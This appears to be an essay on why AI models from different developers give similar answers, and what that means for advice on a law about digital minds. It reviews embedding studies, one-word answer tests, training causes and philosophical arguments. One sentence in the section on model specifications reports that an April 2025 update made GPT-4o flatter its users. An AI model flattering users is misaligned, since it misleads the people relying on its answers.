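To compare the answers, they used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual score for two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

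(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top part multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom part divides out the lengths of the lists, so only their directions count. With lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 in the main comparison. DeepSeek-V3's answers, for example, had an average similarity of 0.86 to one another and 0.81 to those of GPT-4o, which comes from a different company in a different country.

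Two answers can get a high similarity score and still reach different conclusions. An essay arguing that people can harm a machine and one arguing that they can't would probably score as very similar, because they would share a topic and most of their vocabulary. The pluralist needs models to differ in their conclusions, and embeddings measure this only indirectly.

### Similar compared with what?

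In September 2026, critics re-examined these results, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They objected mainly to the baseline, as in the dispute over shared errors on exam questions. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which are typically between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a description of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two people's answers to the same question in the same language would score far higher, even if the people had nothing else in common.

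The critics proposed a harder baseline: the similarity of two answers to the same request that express different ideas. If one answer compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief, the ideas differ but the subject, language and rough length are the same. Such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which makes a score of 0.8 much less remarkable.

Models do repeat ideas, but the original baseline exaggerated how much of the similarity between answers came from this. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity. Among pairs with different ideas, only 20 to 32 per cent did, depending on how the critics sorted the ideas.

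Jiang and colleagues had also pooled 25 models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average, which they took as a sign that the models were hard to tell apart. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model had a style entirely its own, and the critics calculated that they would come from about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. Eight is closer to the result for fully distinct models, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

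Neither side compared the models with people, although the worry about a hivemind is that AI answers will replace more varied human ones. The critics ran a small pilot that paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but did not use the results as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Time is a river

In the original study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

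The critics put the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label the image in every answer. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. They then labelled 2,150 answers from the original study and found a river in 90.2 per cent. The next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5 per cent, and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Many other images appeared rarely, bringing the total to 144 different images, or 78 without one model that had replied with lists of suggestions.

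There was one dominant answer and a tail of less common ones, rather than two clusters. This counts against the original description, but it is weak evidence of variety, since someone who asked for a single metaphor would almost certainly have got a river. The example also favoured the hivemind claim, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

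The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that answers stayed similar even with a method of choosing words designed to add variety, and concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. The critics replied that nobody had shown that this method adds variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

They tested five rewordings of the request on the 15 models and twelve topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most models would say and then do something else. All five increased the spread of the embeddings on average. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 34 per cent of the answers that the labeller could classify. But the labeller could classify fewer answers, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically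 significant amount. Rewording the request seems to make the dominant idea less common without clearly adding new ones.

The dispute has since narrowed. In a revised version from October 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe two visually prominent regions in the time metaphors and accept that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline. They also say that changing how people use a finished model is an important part of the solution. They had already acknowledged that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative writing. Their remaining claim is that models from different companies often offer the same idea when many others were available. The critics haven't refuted this, and their count of river metaphors is some of the clearest evidence for it.

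### Three years of models

Comparing models over time avoids part of the baseline problem. If researchers give older and newer models the same requests, the shared topic should add about the same similarity at every date, so any change in similarity must come from something else.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, made this comparison with 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from the hivemind study and the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe. They compared only models that different companies had released at around the same time, and measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

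The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creativity test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the ordinary requests. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random for each company in each period. The distance fell every time, so the direction of the trend does not depend on which models they included.

The size and meaning of the trend are less certain. The change was small on the ordinary requests, which are closer to what a legislator would ask. On the creativity test, Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as one text. Two long lists tend to have more in common than two short ones, so the lists could have become more similar partly because newer models write more. Patel and colleagues include response length among the things that future work should check.

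Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared embedding similarity scores with human ratings to see what embeddings miss. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and only 0.14 with those for form. A method that matched the two texts sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the ratings for meaning, 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

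Qiu and colleagues then compared models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar, layout and the phrases that open and close an answer. For each measure they calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

where the random distance is that between answers picked at random from all the prompts and models. If two different models are no further apart than two answers from the same model, N is 1. If they are as far apart as random answers, it is 0. For embeddings the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. For one measure of shared wording it was 0.34, and for closing phrases 0.10. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

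Most of the random pairs behind the 0.91 figure answer different requests, and this easy baseline again pushes N towards 1. Two models' answers were about 74 per cent further apart than two answers from one model. On sentence-by-sentence matching, the gap was only 22 per cent, although N was lower there, at 0.81. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures and the plain distances to study change over time.

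To measure the trend, they compared 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in each of the years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10 per cent, which agrees with Patel and colleagues, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6 per cent. Two newer models asked about the bill might be more likely than two older ones to cover the same topics, such as consciousness, ownership and enforcement, but less likely to make the same points about them.

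The distance between models rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Many of these measures have little to do with the pluralist argument. For example, the distance for closing phrases rose by 169 per cent, but an adviser's closing offer of further help does not affect the content of a law. The most relevant result, the rise on sentence matching, is modest. The models were also small, and their sizes varied from year to year, so the leading assistants may have changed differently.

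Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. People who ask the same assistant again for a second opinion may therefore get less variety than they would have a few years ago.

### One-word answers

Much of this uncertainty comes from scoring long texts. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem by limiting each answer to one word. In the latest version, from October 2026, 105 models answered 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Two answers count as the same only if the words match.

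The models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time when asked to pick any word. They named an oak in 95 per cent of answers about trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers.

The census also includes a human comparison, which was missing from the hivemind dispute. Psychologists had earlier asked American students to list members of 20 of the same categories, and Parikh used the first item on each student's list. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Only 31 per cent of the students named an oak first. Fourteen per cent of the students named orange as their first fruit, but the models named it 3 times in 828 answers.

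The two groups are only roughly comparable, since the students wrote lists and all came from one country around 2004. A broader group would probably have varied more. When the category was countries, 66 per cent of the students named the United States, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers. Students in Brazil or Japan would presumably have named their own countries, so people can have strong local habits and still differ widely across the world, whereas a model used in every country gives its users the same habit everywhere.

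Even when models did not give the usual answer, most gave the same alternative. When a model asked for an inventor did not choose Edison, it chose Tesla 95 per cent of the time. When a model asked for a condiment did not name ketchup, it named mustard 91 per cent of the time.

The census does not show a general trend towards sameness. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next, but several latest-generation Claude models moved the other way. When Parikh compared models of similar size, the major companies as a whole showed no clear trend. Of two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base, one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories and the other did so in only 7. Variety seems to depend partly on post-training choices, so developers could probably change it.

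Requests such as naming a tree are a useful test of what models do when nothing in the question favours one answer. Even then, models from more than twenty developers mostly gave the same one. Answering "oak" is not a mistake and does no harm. A question about whether machines can be harmed is different, because it does not have dozens of equally good answers.

### Who hears the less common answer?

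Pluralism fares better when one answer dominates but others still appear than when every answer is the same. If one answer in ten is that machines can be harmed, and a million people ask, about 100,000 of them will hear it. Some may adopt it and argue for it, which is roughly what the weak claim requires. But the person drafting the law asks only a few times, and whether they see the less common answer depends on where the variety lies.

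Suppose every adviser gives the less common answer a tenth of the time. A legislator who asks one adviser the question five times has a 41 per cent chance of hearing that answer at least once. Now suppose one adviser out of ten always gives it and the other nine never do. A legislator who picks one adviser at random has a 10 per cent chance of hearing it, however many times they ask, but asking five different advisers raises the chance to 50 per cent.

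On one-word questions, most current models are closer to the case with fixed advisers. In eight attempts at a question, GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.6 different answers on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 1.2. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning before answering can be switched off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Longer answers leave more room for variation, but the finding that each model's own answers are growing more alike suggests that asking the same model again is a poor way to find a different view.

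Asking another company's model helps, though perhaps not by much. Parikh describes someone who consults three assistants as drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. If 95 per cent of answers are "oak" and the three assistants answer independently, the chance that at least one names another tree is only about 14 per cent.

The legislator could also tell models to avoid the obvious, as the critics of the hivemind study did. This produces different answers, but many of those are alike too. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, compared with 4 when asked just for a fruit. Yet 44 per cent of the answers were durian, and the three most common fruits made up 84 per cent. A request for an unconventional view of machine welfare might similarly produce the best-known unconventional view and leave out an objection that few people have written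 about.

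## Why do separately built models agree?

The companies that build the leading models compete for the same customers and keep many of their methods secret, yet their models give similar answers. *Model Plurality*, a 2024 position paper, looks for the causes in the data, the architecture (the design of the network), the training method, and the wider market of developers and users. It argues that similar models could make people's basic categories more alike, as well as their values. The paper classifies the causes but doesn't measure them, so the size of each has to be estimated from other evidence, some of which is thin.

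### The text they learn from

In pretraining, a model picks up whatever people have written most often. Text in which someone buys, uses or scraps a machine is far more common than text in which someone wrongs one. Two developers who each collected billions of web pages would find roughly the same proportions even if they had no pages in common, just as two pollsters with large random samples get roughly the same result.

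Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that it describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, having learned from so much human text. Han and Liu found that models' answers to a values survey clustered by language more than by model. Training text could explain this too, because a question in Chinese presumably draws on what people have written in Chinese.

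People's writing is varied, so a model that simply reproduced it would be varied too. But even when asked something as open-ended as to name a tree, models varied far less than American students did. Something after pretraining probably narrows the range. The two DeepSeek models Parikh tested share a pretrained base, but one repeated itself far more often than the other, which supports this explanation.

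### Training towards preferred answers

In one common kind of post-training, people or AI graders compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. A penalty discourages the model from straying too far from how it answered before. For a question with two possible answers, the standard theory gives a simple result for a model that this training has fully optimised:

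new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The preference odds are the odds that a grader prefers the first answer to the second, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model calls a machine a mere tool 70 per cent of the time, graders prefer that answer 60 per cent of the time, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The preference odds are then 1.5. Raising them to the power 1/β, which is 10, gives about 58. The pretrained model's odds of giving the "tool" answer are multiplied by that number, so the finished model gives it more than 99 per cent of the time.

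Suppose a rival's pretrained model gives that answer only 30 per cent of the time. If its graders have the same mild preference, the finished model gives it 96 per cent of the time. The two models initially favoured different answers but end up responding almost identically, even though four in ten graders preferred the other answer. Real training stops short of this optimum and rarely concerns a single question, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast results.

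The best test would compare many pretrained models with their finished versions on the same moral questions. Shi and Haupt came fairly close when they trained a small Llama model to prefer answers that philosophers had given. Its simulated answers already varied less than the philosophers' own, and they became even less varied after training. So preference training can reduce variety even when the preferences come from a varied group. However, this result comes from one small model that was imitating other people.

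The argument also requires graders at different companies to like similar things. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that the public's rankings of possible answers largely matched those of a model it had told to apply its Model Spec. OpenAI warned that the model had earlier learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The match might therefore mean that the Spec captures what people want, or that the model read the preferences it had already learned into the Spec.

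### Copying a rival

Distillation is a more direct route to agreement. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the outputs of its own R1. Distillation can also happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, which now includes a lot of chatbot output.

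A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers usually wants its skill at coding or mathematics, but the answers may also carry its habits of judgment. If the stronger model consistently treats machines as tools, the new model may learn to do the same, even though nobody chose that view. One company's specification could likewise influence models whose makers never read it. This should especially worry pluralists, because an open-weight model from a foreign rival looks like an ideal source of dissent but might be a partial copy.

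It is unclear how much of the agreement comes from copying. The two almost indistinguishable models on the Helm leaderboard appear to be related, but nobody has shown publicly that they are. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 showed nearly the same values in The Economist's test, but shared training text or similar graders could explain that as well as copying could. Copying probably doesn't explain all of the overlap in errors between GPT, Claude and Grok, which was as large as the overlap among Google's own models.

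### What the specifications ask for

Developers could also make their models alike by asking them to behave the same way. The two best-known specifications overlap a good deal on contested moral questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to answer questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, norms and cultural views, generally without taking a stance, but to say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a similar passage from Anthropic, which asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and to be fair to people across the political spectrum.

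A legislator who asked both companies' models about digital minds might therefore get two balanced overviews. This is better than two confident denials, but the balance depends on how much space each view gets. OpenAI's 2025 rule was to give each position attention according to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A large minority of philosophers expect some future AI systems to be conscious, so that view would get a substantial part of the answer. An objection that only a dozen people have ever made would get at most a sentence from either model.

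OpenAI drew the line between contested questions and plain wrongs at fundamental violations of human rights, so a wrong done to something that isn't human would normally count as contested. A company applying the same approach in 1750 would probably have asked its model for balanced answers on slavery.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. They sound much like what Anthropic wants, and few people would object to any of them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old, but he thought the contrast with Anthropic had, if anything, widened. OpenAI still mostly writes rules for action and has removed sections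 asking its models to love humanity and be curious, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

The companies also disagree about how much moral thinking a model should do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for the model to pursue on its own. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but the user decides. Anthropic wants Claude to be an ethical agent in its own right. A passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* expresses the hope that Claude, like people, can act well without first settling the hard questions of ethical theory, and in a way that people from many ethical traditions would find sensible.

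These approaches could produce different advice on the bill. OpenAI's model might mention the possible harm to machines as a consequence the legislator had missed, and then draft whatever the legislator wanted. Claude might press the point further, though the aim of seeming sensible to people of many traditions would discourage a conclusion that people in all of those traditions found absurd. The documents also describe the systems differently. OpenAI's 2025 text calls an assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", whereas Anthropic deliberately uses words it would normally reserve for humans. OpenAI was describing what its product is for, but a model trained on that sentence might also infer that the product can't be harmed, which the sentence doesn't claim.

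Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution as strongly Western, with the autonomous individual as its basic unit of moral concern. It compares the constitution to the political liberalism of John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with different outlooks could share. Documents like this would help explain why so many models had secular, individualistic values in The Economist's test. But they can't be the main cause of the agreement, because only two companies publish stand-alone ones, and Huang and colleagues found nearly identical value profiles in ten models from the United States and China.

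Models don't reliably follow the documents either. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, which OpenAI's own Spec forbids. When people press models for their philosophical positions, the models often give the same ones, such as compatibilism, even though an instruction to be balanced gives them no reason to prefer it. The specifications probably explain why models sound alike on contested questions better than they explain why models lean the same way.

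### Perhaps they agree because they are right

Separately built models might agree because they are correct, as competent people often do when they consider a question separately. This can be true even when the models learned the answer from a shared source. For example, every model gives the same chemical formula for water because they all learned it from similar textbooks, and those textbooks are right.

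What matters is whether the models would have given a different answer if the truth had been different. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. When five models all tell the legislator that nobody can harm a machine, the odds that this is true should change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance that all five say so if it is true) / (chance that all five say so if it is false)

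Suppose the legislator starts at even odds on the claim that nobody can harm a machine. Suppose also that the five models work independently, and that each model's answer supports the claim 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false. All five answers would then support the claim 7.8 per cent of the time if it is true and 1.0 per cent of the time if it is false. This agreement is 7.6 times as likely if the claim is true, so the legislator should become 88 per cent confident in it.

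Now add some chance that the text they all learned from would have produced this answer whatever the truth was.

| Chance that shared text fixes the answer | Ratio | Confidence after hearing all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 52% |

Even a modest chance of a common cause greatly weakens agreement as evidence, because five independent models of this quality would rarely all agree. When they do, a common cause becomes a leading explanation. Better models help only up to a point. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the text determines the answer, all the models will say the same false thing at least 10 per cent of the time. The ratio therefore can never exceed 10, and even a thousand nearly perfect models could not raise the legislator's confidence above 91 per cent.

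Chemistry textbooks are good evidence about chemistry because chemists would have written something else if their experiments had come out differently. Most writing about machines is poor evidence about whether some later machine could suffer, because people were writing about looms, cars and calculators and would have written the same sentences either way. The specialist literature on machine consciousness is better evidence, but it is a tiny part of a model's training data.

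The models may still be right, but their agreement gives the legislator little extra evidence, so the legislator has to judge their answer by the reasons they give for it. The same holds for answers that nobody doubts. People can be confident that it is wrong to torture a crab for fun, and getting that answer from five models adds almost nothing, because the models would have given it whether or not it was true.

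### Doubts about moral convergence

In their 2025 Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. They doubt it, and several of their reasons apply to models too.

One explanation is that much present agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. They would disagree once technology let each create exactly the lives they thought best. Models that prioritize the same broad values may similarly agree only because ordinary requests for advice seldom require choosing between the underlying theories.

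Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. Preference training puts this kind of pressure on a model from the start, and nobody can tell from the finished answer whether the pressure or the reasons produced it.

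Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that no one has done much moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, models trained on similar text start with similar views, and a typical answer involves too little further reasoning for them to move far apart.

They find past moral progress only partly reassuring. People whose values come from the modern world will naturally conclude that history has moved towards the right values, and a model trained mostly on modern text would presumably reach the same conclusion. Many past improvements also happened because the victims organised and protested, but future designers could make digital minds that never complain, even about servitude that is bad for them.

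Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, most people would probably find them strange or even alien, and so may refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. The first possibility suggests that training models towards answers people like would push them away from the truth. The second suggests that models give the same answer because they share a starting point. The first half of the dilemma is more doubtful, because some moral claims that seem very secure, such as the one about the crab, are not strange at all, and nobody knows how typical they are.

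### The hopeful case

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AIs will probably get closer to those answers than humans even if they fall short. He rates current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates.

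Adelstein's best argument is an analogy with human beings. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for insight into the nature of time, yet they seem to know some things that no observation could confirm, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. If this ability came with general intelligence, training a model for general intelligence might produce it too. He grants that reasoning might only make a model's beliefs more consistent, in which case a model with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

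He proposes two ways to improve matters, and both treat agreement as a sign of truth. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best reasoners grade the next generation, and the process repeats. Developers could run several of these grading chains and trust the conclusions common to all of them. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which is plausible for the first few generations. But Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, so this bias could produce some of the agreement.

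The second proposal, from Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another might favor simple general theories. The developers would see which AIs did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those AIs questions whose answers nobody can check. This is an improvement because it deliberately varies one possible cause of agreement. But if all the AIs learned their starting intuitions from the same human text, the proposal would not vary those intuitions, and Adelstein accepts that the right starting intuitions may be indispensable in morality.

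He also raises the possibility that a system must be conscious to understand consciousness, or feel pain to see what is bad about it. If today's models feel nothing, they might all share a blind spot that no change of training text would remove, which would bear directly on the law about digital minds. Adelstein replies that AIs can reflect the judgments of humans, who do feel pain, and that people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. The second reply is circular when the question is about digital minds, since people would first have to know which machines were conscious.

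### Observations that would separate the two readings

The legislator could test in an afternoon whether the models' answer depends on the facts, by asking the same question about a pocket calculator, a current chatbot, and a system that copies a human brain cell by cell and begs its owner not to switch it off. On many theories of mind, the last of these could be harmed, so if the models gave the same confident denial all three times, they would probably be repeating a phrase about machines. They would deserve more trust if they drew distinctions and could explain them, although they might have learned those distinctions from the same few philosophers.

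Developers could do more by varying the suspected causes one at a time. If the claim that no one can harm a machine already appears in a pretrained model's answers, the training text is the likely source. If it appears only in the finished model's answers, the source is more likely to be the graders, the specification or a rival's outputs. Someone could then train a model without the suspected cause, for example by removing from the training text every passage that calls machines mere tools. If the claim still appeared, the chance that shared text had fixed the answer would fall. A fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the legislator's confidence from 61 to 81 per cent. Some doubt would remain, because no one can remove everything that human authors have in common.

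Longer reflection would test whether models agree only because they have similar starting points. Developers could have models from different companies work through a question separately for weeks rather than seconds. If similar starting points were the only reason for their initial agreement, their conclusions should diverge. If the models kept agreeing, or diverged and then returned to the same answer through different arguments, their agreement would be harder to attribute to where they started.

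The most convincing result would be a new argument that changed the minds of informed opponents. Philosophers who have long defended the moral status of machines already have replies to the usual objections. If a model produced an objection they had never seen, and many of them gave up their view after trying to answer it, shared training text would be a poor explanation for the models' agreement. The experiment would need a control, because a persuasive model might be able to win people over to anything. The same models should argue equally hard for the opposite conclusion to equally well-informed opponents, and neither group should know that an AI wrote the arguments. Only a clear difference between the two success rates would favour one conclusion over the other.

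## Which errors can disagreement between models not reveal?

Comparing the answers of several models can expose a mistake only if somebody asks the relevant question and at least one model doesn't repeat the mistake, so the chance of exposing it is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second once the question is asked. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a legislator will ask about the point on which a bill is mistaken, and that each model independently has a 30 per cent chance of answering correctly. One model would expose the error 3 per cent of the time, and ten models would expose it 9.7 per cent of the time. Adding more models could never raise this above 10 per cent, because they don't make the legislator more likely to ask.

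Disagreement between models may not reveal an error if every answer rests on the same mistaken presupposition, or if nobody asks the question. Measuring how often models agree helps little in either case, because researchers have to choose the questions before they can compare the answers.

### What every answer takes for granted

Suppose the legislator accepts that AI systems may have welfare and asks three advisers how much weight that welfare deserves. The bill would regulate a service that uses five models to hold a billion conversations a day. One adviser would give each conversation a hundredth of the weight of a day in a person's life, another a thousandth and the third a ten-thousandth. The daily total would then equal the weight of 10 million, 1 million or 100,000 days of human life, and a committee spends months arguing about which figure is right.

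All three advisers counted conversations. If the model is the being that can be harmed, and conversations are only things it does, there are five such beings, not a billion. If each model got the weight the advisers gave each conversation, the total would fall by a factor of 200 million, while the advisers' totals differ by only a factor of 100. A model might deserve more weight than a conversation, but nobody would ask how much more until they noticed that there was a choice of unit. Advisers who all counted models could make the opposite mistake and overlook a billion beings that each exist for one conversation.

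The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that every question depends on presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* gives the example of "What is that thing for?", which arises only if the person asking presupposes that the thing is for something. Similarly, asking how much weight each conversation deserves presupposes that conversations are the things to weigh. People who answer a question usually accept what it presupposes, so even sharply conflicting answers can share a presupposition.

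Collingwood distinguished relative presuppositions from absolute ones. A doctor who prescribes aspirin to make a patient sweat makes the relative presupposition that aspirin has this effect, which research could overturn. The doctor also presupposes that a cause is something people can produce or prevent to get a result. This presupposition is absolute because nobody could question it and still practise medicine.

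The choice of conversations as the unit is a relative presupposition, because it is also a possible answer to the question of what counts as one digital mind. Some philosophers already discuss that question, and the committee could take it up. A better candidate for an absolute presupposition is that welfare comes in amounts that belong to separate individuals and can be added together. Someone who gave that up would say the committee was doing the wrong kind of calculation rather than propose a fourth figure, and the other advisers might reasonably feel that this person had not answered the question.

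Collingwood's account also suggests that some visible disagreements are misleading. He imagined a car that stops on a steep hill, where a physicist explains that driving uphill takes more power than driving on the level, and a mechanic points to a loose cable. Their explanations are compatible because they answer different questions about the cause. Similarly, two AI advisers could disagree about whether closing a conversation harms anyone only because one counts each model as an individual and the other counts each conversation. The legislator would probably think they disagreed about whether machines can feel, and ask for more evidence on that.

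Collingwood thought that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, and that it is nonsense to ask for evidence of them. If so, models that share one are not sharing an error. Ketner (1973), in *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions*, instead reads them as beliefs that function in a particular way, and beliefs can be mistaken. A reader who agrees with Collingwood can still worry about shared presuppositions if an error is defined as an answer that people would give up after fuller reflection. For example, a society might later abandon the idea of adding up different people's welfare and regret the laws it had based on it.

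### Questions nobody has thought of

Disagreement between models cannot reveal a question that none of them has considered. In 1900 people disagreed about abortion, but no clinic had a frozen embryo, so nobody was arguing about what was owed to one. Polling every moral philosopher then alive would not have revealed that this question was missing. Similarly, a law on digital minds might define an AI system as a trained program running on a computer, which would leave out some later kind of being. Nobody can give a proper example of such a being, because describing it makes it possible to ask about it.

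The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists regularly fail to think of alternatives that their evidence supports just as well. They often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they considered. According to his entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics in its day also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. When those theories were dominant, the evidence for them also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably have well-supported alternatives that nobody has thought of.

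Comparing the models' answers teaches us less if the right answer may not be among them. Suppose the models offer four answers to a question about digital minds, and their arguments make one answer 90 per cent likely, assuming that one of the four is right. If there is a 30 per cent chance that all four are wrong, the favoured answer is only 63 per cent likely to be right. Even conclusively ruling out the other three would raise this only to 70 per cent.

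The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher replied to arguments of this kind that critics should first produce the rival explanation, which scientists would then consider. His reply has some force, since a legislator can't postpone every law because someone might later think of a better question. Stanford answers that the historical record gives a specific reason for doubt, beyond the bare possibility of being wrong.

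Peter Godfrey-Smith made an objection closer to the pluralist's argument. He suggested that modern scientific communities may miss fewer alternatives because they are larger and better connected, even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than their predecessors. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replied that communities had become more uniform as they grew. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists were wealthy amateurs who were free to pursue eccentric ideas. Professional scientists' livelihoods depend on what their colleagues think of their work, and after the Second World War they increasingly needed reviewers to approve their proposals before they could begin. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional medical treatments higher than invented studies of unorthodox ones, although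 the evidence was equally strong.

On this view, adding people helps only if they are free to pursue ideas that their peers think misguided. AI models resemble the professionals here, because during training graders reward the answers they prefer, before anyone else sees them. Ten more models trained this way may give many competent answers to familiar questions but raise very few unfamiliar ones.

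In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén defends more confidence in science than Stanford does, but agrees that much depends on how scientific communities are structured and how long they have had to find a rival theory. If thousands of people have searched independently for an alternative for two centuries without success, there may well not be one. Few people have worked on what would count as one digital mind, most of them only recently, so the absence of other proposals is weak evidence that none exist.

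### Why a question may stay off the agenda

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by finding out who got their way in disputes over redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people were influential on different issues, which suggested that no single elite ran the city. A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" that Dahl had looked only at issues that came up for decision, when people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. Stone (2006) describes their position as neither elitist nor pluralist.

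Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits through it in silence. The professor may fear seeming disloyal, or expect to be alone in objecting. The minutes would record no dispute, so someone who read only them would conclude that everyone was content.

Tests of pluralism among AI models have the same weakness as Dahl's study. If rival models gave varied answers to every question in the PhilPapers survey, that would be good evidence that they disagree about those 100 questions. The survey asks whether current or future AI systems are conscious, but a philosopher can answer without deciding whether an "AI system" is a model, a conversation or something else.

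The question of units can stay off the committee's agenda without anyone suppressing it. A helpful assistant mostly answers what the user asks. If the legislator wants a figure per conversation, an assistant that supplies one has done its job, and one that keeps questioning the request may seem obstructive. Developers who compete for customers have a reason to avoid seeming obstructive. An assistant could briefly mention the choice of unit before giving the figure, but the legislator would have to realise how much depended on that choice.

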